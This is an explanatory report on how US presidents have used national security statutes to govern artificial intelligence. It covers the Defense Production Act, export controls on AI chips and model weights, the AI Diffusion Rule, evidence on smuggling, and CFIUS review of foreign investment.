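# National Security Law as a Vehicle for US Artificial Intelligence Policy

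## How national security statutes differ from ordinary regulation

The United States has no general federal statute on artificial intelligence. Some states have passed their own laws, but federally, presidents of both parties have governed the technology mainly through statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes: defence production, exports, foreign investment, economic emergencies and government purchasing. By December 2026 they had applied these statutes to computer chips, trained AI models, the reporting of safety tests and the choice of AI companies the Pentagon may buy from. The statutes on export controls and foreign investment review took their present form on 13 August 2018, when a single defence bill overhauled both.

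### How an ordinary rule comes about

An agency that wants to regulate a pollutant, for example, first needs a statute that gives it power over the subject. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 then governs how the agency may use that power. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* reproduces the central provision, section 553. The agency must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, that cites its legal authority and gives either the terms of the proposed rule or a description of the issues. Anyone may then submit data, views or arguments, which the agency must consider. The final rule must include a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose, and it usually cannot take effect until at least 30 days after publication.

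Lawyers call this procedure notice and comment. A company or a citizens' group that objects to the rule can sue, and a judge can strike the rule down if the agency went beyond what its statute allows, skipped a step or gave reasons that do not fit the evidence. The judge decides based on a record made up of the published draft, the comments and the agency's answers.

### How a security statute works

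Under a security statute, Congress has already granted the power to act, often decades earlier and in broad terms. To use it, the president or a senior official makes a finding, a written statement that some condition in the statute exists. The resulting order, licence requirement or payment can take effect at once.

Findings under national security statutes can be very short. Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026) quotes one from a memorandum of 11 June 2026, made public five days later: "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense". This finding, which largely restates the statute's own test as a conclusion, allowed the government to arrange voluntary agreements among weapons makers. An agency issuing an ordinary regulation would probably lose in court if it answered a year of public comments with so little explanation.

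A finding made on defence grounds can also be used to justify spending with little connection to the military. In April 2026 President Trump determined that natural gas capacity was critical to defence operations. In October the Energy Department cited that determination when it put $42 million towards a pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, over the opposition of New York officials, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees a pattern across administrations of both parties. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), he calls the law "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". Congress shares the responsibility because it has repeatedly widened the statutory meaning of "national defense", which now includes energy production, homeland security, space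 and the protection of critical infrastructure.

Officials can also use these laws to issue orders to a single company. An ordinary rule binds everyone in a category, so a whole industry has reason to read the draft and complain about it. Without publishing a rule, export officials can send one firm an "is-informed letter" telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular export.

### Five sets of powers

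The Defense Production Act (DPA) dates from September 1950, early in the Korean War. It originally had seven titles, which included powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages. Congress let four of them lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three that survive. Title I lets the president require a company to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work, when the president "deems" this necessary or appropriate for national defence. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII is a mix of other provisions, including the power that presidents first applied to AI developers, which is to demand information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", in the words of the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports;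 subpoenas; right to counsel*.

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has lately renewed it for only months at a time. The act lapsed in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) describes the next extension, from 30 January to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap budget package that became law on 2 September, then moved the date to 11 December. The information power continues for two years after the act ends. A reform bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to 2031 and confine Title I to declared emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026.

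The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) governs civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses ("dual-use" items). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes two layers of control. The first is a list of items that need a licence for some or all destinations. The second is a set of catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items of American origin when the buyer or intended use raises concern. The government can apply both without declaring an emergency. The rules also apply within the United States. Showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California, for example, counts as an export to that colleague's home country (a "deemed export").

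The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, and some smaller stakes and property deals, for security risk. The committee can negotiate conditions with the parties, but only the president can block a deal or order a buyer to sell. The president must first find credible evidence that the foreign party might impair national security and conclude that other laws offer no adequate remedy. The CFIUS statute was written into the Defense Production Act (DPA), but it is permanent and would remain in force if the DPA's temporary provisions lapsed.

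The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the legal basis for most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president may then block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Each declaration lasts a year, but presidents can renew it indefinitely, and some have remained in force for decades.

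The last set consists of procurement exclusion laws. One, in title 10 of the U.S. Code, lets the defence secretary and the heads of the military services keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems. Another, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, extends similar powers to civilian agencies. Both require a finding of supply chain risk, which broadly means the danger that an adversary could sabotage or subvert a product to spy on or disable the system that contains it. An excluded supplier loses business but is not fined, and other contractors that build its products into theirs may lose business too.

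| Law | Who decides | Trigger | Whom it reaches | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | President, or agencies acting for the president | A judgment that national defence needs the action | Companies able to fill an order; for information, any person | Up to $10,000 or one year in prison, or both |
| ECRA | Commerce Department (BIS) | A listed item, or a risky buyer or use | Exporters, and foreign firms that handle covered items | Criminal: up to $1 million and 20 years. Civil: $300,000 (before inflation adjustment) or twice the deal's value. Loss of export rights |
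| CFIUS statute | Committee reviews; president blocks | Credible evidence of a threat from a foreign investor | Parties to the deal | Forced sale; fines that can reach the deal's value |
| IEEPA | President, usually through the Treasury | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | Anyone under US jurisdiction who deals with the foreign party | Criminal: up to $1 million and 20 years. Civil: $250,000 (before inflation adjustment) or twice the deal's value |
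| Procurement exclusion laws | Defence secretary or agency head | Written finding of supply chain risk | Federal suppliers and subcontractors | Loss of contracts |

### Exemptions from notice and comment

Three different texts determine whether national security rules are exempt from public comment. The common claim that they are exempt is therefore roughly right for exports, half right for the Defense Production Act (DPA), and open to argument for much else.

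The APA itself contains the general exception. Section 553 does not apply "to the extent that there is involved" a military or foreign affairs function of the United States. The phrase "to the extent" suggests that an agency may skip comment only for the part of a rule that concerns such a function, and the size of that part can itself be disputed. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio determined, according to a summary by NAFSA, an association of international educators, that all federal work on border control, immigration and "cross-border transactions" falls within the foreign affairs function. On a natural reading, cross-border transactions include chip sales and foreign investment. Decades earlier, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) had recommended a narrower exception and urged agencies to take comments voluntarily in the meantime.

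Section 553 also exempts matters relating to government contracts, and so most purchasing decisions, though a separate procurement statute requires comment on some purchasing rules. It also lets an agency skip public comment for "good cause" if the agency publishes its reasons.

ECRA goes much further. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts functions exercised under the act from the APA's rulemaking sections and its chapter on court review, with exceptions for penalty cases. BIS therefore need not argue that a particular chip rule involves foreign affairs. Two congressional committees, rather than the public, receive advance notice of changes to the EAR and an explanation of their purpose. The exclusion predates 2018. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* shows nearly the same wording in the earlier Export Administration Act, though that act also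 had a subsection on public participation, which ECRA's procedural section lacks. Elsewhere, ECRA does require a comment period when the government identifies "emerging and foundational" technologies for control, and BIS often invites comments on rules already in force.

DPA regulations are exempt from the APA, but the U.S. Code's *Public participation in rulemaking* imposes similar requirements. The agency must publish the regulation in the Federal Register, allow at least 30 days for comment, and include written responses in the final text. An official can postpone these steps for a temporary rule in "urgent and compelling circumstances". The same requirements apply to CFIUS regulations because the CFIUS statute is part of the same chapter. The version Congress replaced in 1992 was less strict. An agency could satisfy it by stating that it had consulted industry, or that special circumstances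 had prevented it from doing so, and the rule remained valid even if the statement later proved inaccurate.

The duty applies to regulations, however, and much of what the DPA authorises happens by other means, such as presidential findings, subpoenas and priority orders to individual factories. The words "or otherwise" in the information power leave the choice of instrument largely to the government. This matters for a fast-moving technology because a letter can be written in an afternoon, while a regulation can take years. *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014) records that BIS first proposed changes to its Title I priority-order regulations in June 2010, received one comment, issued a second proposal and finished in August 2014.

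### Why presidents used these laws for AI

Ordinary rulemaking requires a statute, and no statute gave an agency authority over the development of general-purpose AI models as such. Agencies could regulate AI only within their own fields, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. The executive branch could, however, use existing national security powers without a new vote in Congress.

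In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) reviewed which existing laws could help the government track and license AI hardware and the creation and spread of advanced models. Among the most promising were the Defense Production Act, the Export Administration Regulations and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, all of which were already in use. They also included ordinary consumer protection law, but thought the Federal Trade Commission was unlikely to use it for licensing. Their short answer to whether existing powers could support a full oversight regime was "no", and they added that Congress should, in the vast majority of cases, have some input into licensing a transformative technology.

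The orders that followed repeatedly refer to model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. That makes them a natural target for export law, which already covers blueprints and software.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which the model trains. By this estimate, a model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Rule writers like this measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Better methods let later developers reach the same ability with less compute, so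 a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated.

A frontier model is a model whose capabilities are at or near the highest of its time. The threshold is meant to rise as models improve, so a model can stop qualifying within months even if its weights don't change.

These features help explain the appeal of powers that officials can use immediately and revise just as quickly. They also raise two questions that the record since 2018 bears on. The first is how much faster and more broadly the government can act on AI under these statutes than it otherwise could, and what it can compel companies to do without a new law. The second is what relying on these statutes rules out, when the public may never see a draft or a standard, courts review less than usual, and a harm counts only if someone can describe it as a threat to national security.

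## Export controls on chips and model weights, 2018 to January 2025

Export controls were the first of these powers that the government applied to AI. In August 2018 Congress passed ECRA, which required the executive branch to identify, with public comment, the new technologies that needed control. Four years later BIS restricted the most important AI chips by private letter, and six weeks after that it issued a rule restricting them without first publishing a draft. By January 2025 it required licences for such chips worldwide, with exceptions for allies and small orders, and had extended the controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models.

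### How an export comes to need a licence

An exporter first determines whether an item is "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations). Nearly everything in the United States is, as is anything of American origin anywhere in the world. Foreign-made goods are also covered if they contain more than a set share of controlled American parts (usually 25 per cent by value), or if their makers relied on certain American technology. The regulations do not cover published information or the results of fundamental research, meaning research whose findings scientists ordinarily share. These exclusions matter a great deal for AI because so much of the field's knowledge is public.

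The exporter then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character code. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. In 4E091, which BIS later created for model weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Each entry gives a reason for control, which determines the destinations that require a licence. The rules are strictest for countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

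The exporter must also check the catch-all controls. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions it considers a risk, and other provisions cover uses such as missiles. If no exception applies, the exporter must apply for a license, and officials judge the application under a stated policy. Under a "presumption of denial," they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to.

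### The search for emerging technologies

In November 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), which gave the public 30 days to comment on the search for "emerging and foundational" technologies. The statute requires officials to consider how far a technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread. Once they identify a technology, they must at least require a licence for exports to embargoed countries.

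The notice listed fourteen fields, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight. Under AI it named eleven branches, including neural networks, reinforcement learning, computer vision, machine translation, deepfakes, AI cloud technologies and "AI chipsets". Most of these are areas of research rather than products. A licence requirement for all "natural language processing" would have covered ordinary spelling checkers. BIS also said it did not want to control fundamental research, and it asked commenters how to define an emerging technology.

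The AI software control that followed was narrow. In January 2020 BIS began requiring a licence for exports, except to Canada, of certain software that trains a neural network to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images. The control covered only software that could do all four of these things: let a user mark examples of an object through a graphical interface; standardise the examples for scale, colour and rotation; train the network on them; and find matching objects in new images. BIS placed the control in a temporary category and took comments after it was in force.

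Cremean finds that the government marked AI as high-risk but was slow to write list-based controls for it, and that its software controls covered only niche, closed products. Cremean attributes this restraint to the statute, because many software controls would fail its test of whether they slow a technology's spread.

### From private letters to a public rule

An is-informed letter is named after the wording of the EAR. Under several end-use provisions, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that an item is going to a forbidden use, or if BIS informs it that the risk of such a use is unacceptable. The wording goes back to the catch-all controls of the early 1990s, which the government adopted to keep ordinary goods out of foreign missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Officials can give the notice orally if they follow it with a written version within two working days.

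On 26 August 2022 Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI models, received such a notice. It immediately needed a licence to send its A100 chip, its forthcoming H100, or any system containing them to China, Hong Kong or Russia. The requirement also applied to any future Nvidia chip roughly as powerful as the A100. The government cited the risk of military use or diversion. AMD, a competitor, received similar instructions covering its own top chip. The public found out because Nvidia is a publicly traded company, and five days later it told investors that about $400 million of expected quarterly sales to China were at risk.

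The government was now using a tool for stopping suspicious shipments to regulate a class of product. Because so few firms sold the relevant chips, letters to Nvidia and AMD had much of the effect of a rule. Anyone else who planned to design or buy such chips had to infer the limits from what the two companies disclosed.

BIS made the policy public on 7 October 2022 in a rule that added control list entries for advanced chips and the computers that contain them. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment and sales to Chinese supercomputer projects. It required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before helping China's advanced chip factories, even if the goods involved contained nothing American.

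The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the 2022 chip controls without a public draft. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the controls a year later, the agency answered companies that had wanted one. It argued that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment and stockpile supercomputer parts. BIS also said that it had consulted its standing committees of industry experts, that the Export Control Reform Act allowed it to act without a proposed rule, and that it had issued most of its older rules in final or interim form too. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the text, and another that BIS had not seemed ready to explain its own rule when people asked.

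BIS received 43 comments after it imposed the controls and made some changes in response. It simplified the performance calculation, replaced a vague clause about items of similar performance with a list of named entries, and confirmed that the limits on US persons did not cover published information or fundamental research, which universities had worried they might. By then the controls had been in force for a year, and commenters had been given no chance to argue beforehand about whether to impose them.

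The government continued to issue letters and notices alongside the public rules. The October 2023 revision gave exporters until 17 November to comply, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia, the company with the most at stake, that the requirement applied to its data-centre chips immediately.

### How the rule measures a chip

The control list rates chips by "total processing performance". Neural networks spend most of their effort multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, and engineers count this combined step as two operations. The formula is:

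total processing performance = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The formula includes bit length because a chip can usually process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and multiplying by bit length makes the two speeds comparable. Data sheets already count each step as two operations, so in practice the score is the advertised speed times the bit length. The threshold of 4,800 equals 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts. Manufacturers sometimes advertise a doubled speed for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but the doubled speed does not count under the rule.

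Nvidia's specifications for the A100 give 156 trillion steps, or 312 trillion operations, per second at 16 bits. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, just 4 per cent above the threshold. Officials had evidently set the threshold to cover that chip. The table applies the same calculation to two other chips.

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second, 16 bits | Total processing performance | Chip area (mm²) | Performance density | Licence needed for China after October 2023? |
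|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | No |

Under the 2022 version of the rule, a chip needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed of its chips, slowed the connection to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Both remained legal to sell there for about a year. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s.

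In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test and added "performance density", a chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres. BIS explained that buyers could otherwise combine many small chips to match one restricted chip. The new rule required a licence for data-centre chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. If a manufacturer divided an A100 into three equal parts, each would score only 1,664 but would still need a licence, because its density would remain 6.0. Exporters could ship a band of weaker chips to China after notifying BIS. Chips for other uses, such as gaming, still needed no licence if they scored below 4,800.

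Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It fell outside even the weaker band, which began at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, but with much of it disabled, which lowers both the score and the density because the area stays the same.

The formula also measures only arithmetic performance. The H20 has faster memory than the H100, and memory speed often matters more when a finished model is answering questions. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026), Senate Banking Committee testimony by a fellow of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, attributes the H20's usefulness for running AI at scale to its faster memory. The government blocked exports of the chip in April 2025 and allowed them again that July.

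### Goods made abroad with American technology

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them, so a control on shipments from American ports would miss most of the trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates that trade partly through the foreign direct product rule, which treats certain goods as subject to American law even if nobody in the United States made, sold or handled them.

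BIS applies the foreign direct product rule to AI chips that meet three conditions. The chip must be the direct product of listed American technology or software, or come from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Practically every advanced chip factory depends on American tools, so this condition excludes very little. The chip must also meet the performance thresholds, and it must be going to a covered destination or customer. TSMC therefore needs an American licence if a Chinese company designs an AI chip above the threshold and orders it from TSMC.

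The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959, and for sixty years it dealt mostly with military goods and, later, satellites. In 2020 the first Trump administration applied it to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, and removed the condition about the type of product. Almost any foreign-made product derived from specified US technology, software or equipment then needed a licence if Huawei was a party to the sale. In 2023 Seagate, which makes hard drives, agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei. The drives were not sensitive enough to have their own entry on the control list, but the rule covered them because the factories that made them used equipment derived from US technology.

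Critics charge that the executive branch expanded the rule without outside checks. Congress did not vote on the 2020 change or on the later extensions, and foreign governments have no effective court in which to contest them. A company could argue in an American court that BIS has exceeded ECRA, but the act exempts actions under it from most of the APA, judges tend to defer on national security, and a firm that depends on BIS for licences has reason not to sue. Critics also see signs of economic bargaining. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms, then suspended the extension within weeks as part of a deal with China. Critics question how much security depended on a restriction that officials were willing to trade away.

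Feith objects to the suspension for the opposite reason, that it let restricted companies keep buying through unlisted subsidiaries. The charge of unchecked growth is weaker against the AI chip rule than against the Huawei version, because the chip rule still specifies which products it covers, and anyone can look up the numbers.

### Why chips became the main lever

Training a frontier model takes data, skilled people, algorithms and computing power. Algorithms spread through papers and published code, which export law does not restrict, and people can change jobs. Computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects, expensive and needed in large numbers, and a handful of companies control their production. Nvidia designs most of them and TSMC makes most of them, printing the finest circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A government with influence over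 these firms can affect the whole market.

Chip export controls are powerful because training the largest models requires so many chips. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take one chip about 8,000 years and 25,000 chips about four months. A developer that cannot assemble tens of thousands of chips therefore cannot compete at that scale, however good its engineers are.

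Chips also suited the statute better than AI itself did. Officials had struggled in 2018 to define emerging AI technologies, but they could score a chip's performance and publish a threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the 2023 rule by citing uses such as automatic target recognition, cyberattacks and guidance for hypersonic weapons, but the same chips also train translation software and medical models. A rule with a military justification therefore also limits how much civilian AI a country can build, which may be unavoidable with a general-purpose technology.

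### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the chip licence requirement to the whole world through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), again an interim final rule. The rule took effect immediately, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, and comments were also due on 15 May. BIS presented the delay as a way to meet ECRA's requirement for "transparent, predictable, and timely" rules.

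The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) put countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could generally buy chips after signing a certification. China and other countries under an arms embargo, along with Macau, faced a presumption of denial. Most countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the Gulf states, fell in between.

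Each middle-tier country had an allocation of 790 million points of processing performance for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 points per chip. Officials would normally approve licences within the allocation and refuse them beyond it. A government that gave the United States security assurances could receive up to double the allocation. Each buyer could order up to 26.9 million points (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence.

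Large data-centre operators could obtain a general authorisation if they accepted detailed conditions. A company from the United States or a partner country could place no more than a quarter of its AI computing power outside the partner group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Operators had to report their chip inventories twice a year and build server areas without windows. They were also responsible for preventing the chips from being used for censorship, arbitrary surveillance or abusive genetic collection. These limits on use gave some protection to people living under foreign governments, but the rule did not similarly protect Americans from harm by AI in areas such as housing or employment.

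#### The first control on model weights

The rule also contained the first export control on the weights of general-purpose AI models. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and required a licence to send their weights to any country, with an exception for companies from the partner group. Officials would by default refuse licences for customers based elsewhere. American developers did not need a licence for each foreign engineer, since the rule exempted regular permanent employees of companies based in the United States or a partner country.

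BIS also applied the foreign direct product idea here. If a developer abroad trained such a model on controlled chips, the weights became subject to American law. BIS thus extended its claim of jurisdiction from an American tool to the Taiwanese factory that used it, then to the chip, and then to the weights that a foreign company had produced in its own country.

The threshold was high for its time. DeepSeek's V3 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At an estimated six operations per weight per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The chip caps alone would not have prevented a middle-tier country from training a model at the threshold, because 50,000 H100s could do it in about two months. BIS therefore forbade authorised data centres to train such models outside the partner group without permission.

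Openly published weights were exempt, so a developer needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil but not to post them online for everyone. The exemption followed from the general principle that published technology is outside the EAR, and BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. The control also did not apply to a closed model if training it had taken less computing power than someone would need to match the best published model. The reasoning was that there was little point in restricting an ability that anyone could download. Each stronger open model would therefore have raised the threshold and released some closed models from control.

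Export controls still did not cover selling access to a model over the internet, and the government did not use export law against such access until June 2026. The Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS announced shortly before the May 2025 compliance date that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it.

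### Evidence on effectiveness and smuggling

The best evidence for the controls concerns hardware. Feith, who wants them tightened, cites estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's newest chip, on sale since early 2026, still falls short of Nvidia's H100, from 2022. The gap in total production is even larger. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected American production in 2026 to equal 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips and Huawei's to equal 62,000 to 160,000, about 1 to 2 per cent of the American total. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described the chip shortage as a constraint.

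These figures measure the gap but cannot show how much of it the controls caused. The case that the controls contributed is clearest for chipmaking machines. Since 2019 the Netherlands, in coordination with Washington, has kept ASML's most advanced equipment out of China, and Chinese factories have been unable to produce frontier chips at scale without it.

Smuggling has offset part of the controls' effect. Independent analysts whom Feith cites estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered China illegally through 2025. The middle estimate of about 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The range is too wide to rely on an exact figure, but even the lowest estimate is enough for many training runs at the frontier of early 2025. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a large American server maker, over an alleged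 $2.5 billion scheme to move servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia.

Smuggling on this scale suggests that the controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China without cutting it off. Feith reads the smuggling, along with Chinese complaints, as evidence that the policy is "biting". This is partly right, since buyers would not need smugglers if the chips were freely on sale. But by this reasoning, more smuggling would always be better evidence of success, up to the point where China had all the chips it wanted.

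Some of the leakage was lawful. Chinese companies can rent chips in data centres in South-East Asia or even Virginia, because export law traditionally applies when an item moves, and a rented chip stays where it is. BIS seems to have opened another route when it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. Restrictions on Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries had become part of that rule, so subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia could apparently buy servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 that such sales need a licence. It had suspended the rule by announcement, and if it had published a draft first, someone might have noticed the unintended effect on subsidiaries.

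If the export controls were meant to keep Chinese models well behind American ones, the results are poor. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) puts the gap for recent Chinese models at only a few months. Stockpiled and rented chips help explain this. So does distillation, in which a developer asks a rival's model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Feith accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this at scale. A chip shortage may also limit how many customers a company can serve, or how many experiments it can run, more than it limits the quality of the company's best model. On this evidence, the controls have limited China's computing power but have not done much to hold back its best models.

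Export controls also have costs at home. Bloomfield and Gordon cite Federal Reserve research that found chip controls reduced the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion, and that Chinese customers turned to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. In 2022 Chinese orders made up more than a fifth of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm. Companies invest more in research when they can sell to a larger market, so losing China could eventually weaken the lead that the controls are meant to protect. Bloomfield and Gordon accept that in the short run, with chip factories already at capacity, Nvidia can sell elsewhere whatever it does not sell in China, but they expect a smaller market to reduce long-term investment.

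Cremean also doubts the policy, concluding that hardware controls bring limited benefits even if the government runs them efficiently. Critics often object that controls push China to build its own chip industry. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without any comparable American controls, which suggests that it would have pursued chips anyway. The argument is persuasive about Beijing's intentions but less so about Chinese companies, which had little reason to buy inferior local chips while they could get Nvidia's.

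Policy has also swung back and forth, which Bloomfield and Gordon trace to changes in who pays for research. In 1960 the federal government funded 65 per cent of American research and development and was a leading customer for new technology, so companies tolerated strict controls on sales to the Soviet bloc. By 2024 the federal share was 19 per cent, and business paid 75 per cent. Chip companies now have the motive and the means to lobby against controls, and because officials can loosen a rule as quickly as they tightened it, lobbying can succeed within months. Bloomfield and Gordon would pair stricter controls with tax credits for research in the affected industries, so that companies have less reason to fight them. They concede some force to the objection that this would give public money to some of the richest companies in the world.

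## Screening foreign investment in American AI and American investment abroad, 2018 to 2026

Export licences govern what an American company ships abroad or shows to foreigners, but a foreign investor can get close to the same technology by buying the company, or a small stake with a board seat. The August 2018 defence bill that contained ECRA therefore also rewrote the law on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), through the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA). American investment in foreign technology companies stayed almost unregulated until January 2025, when the Treasury began to restrict investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology.

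### A CFIUS case from filing to decision

Suppose a fund in Abu Dhabi agrees to buy 12 per cent of a Californian start-up that designs advanced AI chips, and will appoint one of the start-up's directors. The two file jointly with CFIUS, and can submit either a full notice or a shorter declaration. CFIUS must answer a declaration within 30 days, according to its annual report to Congress for 2025. It can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, open a review on its own initiative, or tell the parties that it cannot decide from the declaration alone. In 2025 it cleared 92 of 140 declarations (66 per cent), down from 78 per cent in 2024.

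A full notice starts a review of up to 45 days. Nine federal departments and offices take part, including Defense, Commerce, Justice and the White House science office, and they consider only how the deal would affect national security. If they need more time, they can open an investigation of up to 45 days, with a 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances. Of the 207 notices filed in 2025, 114 led to an investigation.

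If CFIUS finds no unresolved risk, the deal gets a "safe harbor", which means that neither the committee nor the president will reopen it unless, for example, the parties gave false information. If conditions could deal with a risk, CFIUS negotiates a mitigation agreement. For the chip start-up, the agreement might bar the fund from seeing circuit designs, keep certain engineering work in the United States, install a government-approved security officer, and let officials inspect the premises. CFIUS attached measures to 25 of the notices from 2025, about 12 per cent. At the end of that year it was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, and its agencies had made 40 site visits.

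If conditions on a deal would not be enough, CFIUS can refer it to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it or order a sale and must announce the decision publicly. The statute bars courts from reviewing the president's findings, but in 2014 Ralls, a Chinese-owned wind-farm company, won the right to see and answer the unclassified evidence.

Few cases reach a presidential decision. Between 2016 and 2025 companies filed 2,263 notices and presidents issued nine decisions. Companies usually give way earlier. In 2025 they withdrew 61 notices, mostly after CFIUS had told them that the deal posed a risk. They refiled 51, which restarted the clock and gave both sides more time to bargain, and abandoned the other ten deals. The deadlines are therefore less strict than they look, since a difficult case can go through the whole cycle more than once. Lapses in government funding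 also suspended the deadlines in active cases, for more than 120 days in total.

Most CFIUS filings are voluntary, but a buyer who does not file takes a risk. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) notes that CFIUS's power to review a deal after it closes never expires. In 2025 officials found thousands of possible unreported deals, investigated 90, opened formal inquiries into 62 and requested nine filings.

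### What the 2018 reform added

Before FIRRMA, CFIUS could review only deals that gave a foreign investor control of an American business. Venture capital investors seldom take control. They typically buy 5 or 15 per cent of a start-up and receive a board seat and regular briefings, which may be enough for an investor interested in the technology.

FIRRMA extended CFIUS's jurisdiction to minority stakes in businesses that develop critical technology, run critical infrastructure or hold sensitive personal data on Americans, such as genetic test results. CFIUS can review a stake of any size if the investor gets non-public technical information, a right to sit on the board or observe its meetings, or a say in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data. The law also extended jurisdiction to purchases and leases of land near military bases and other sensitive sites.

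Filing became compulsory for two kinds of deals. In the first, an investor with substantial backing from a foreign government buys at least a quarter of the votes in one of these sensitive businesses. The second covers certain investments in companies that make or develop critical technology. The parties must file at least 30 days before closing. If they do not, CFIUS can fine them up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. In 2025, 51 of the 140 declarations were compulsory, and CFIUS formally found two failures to file.

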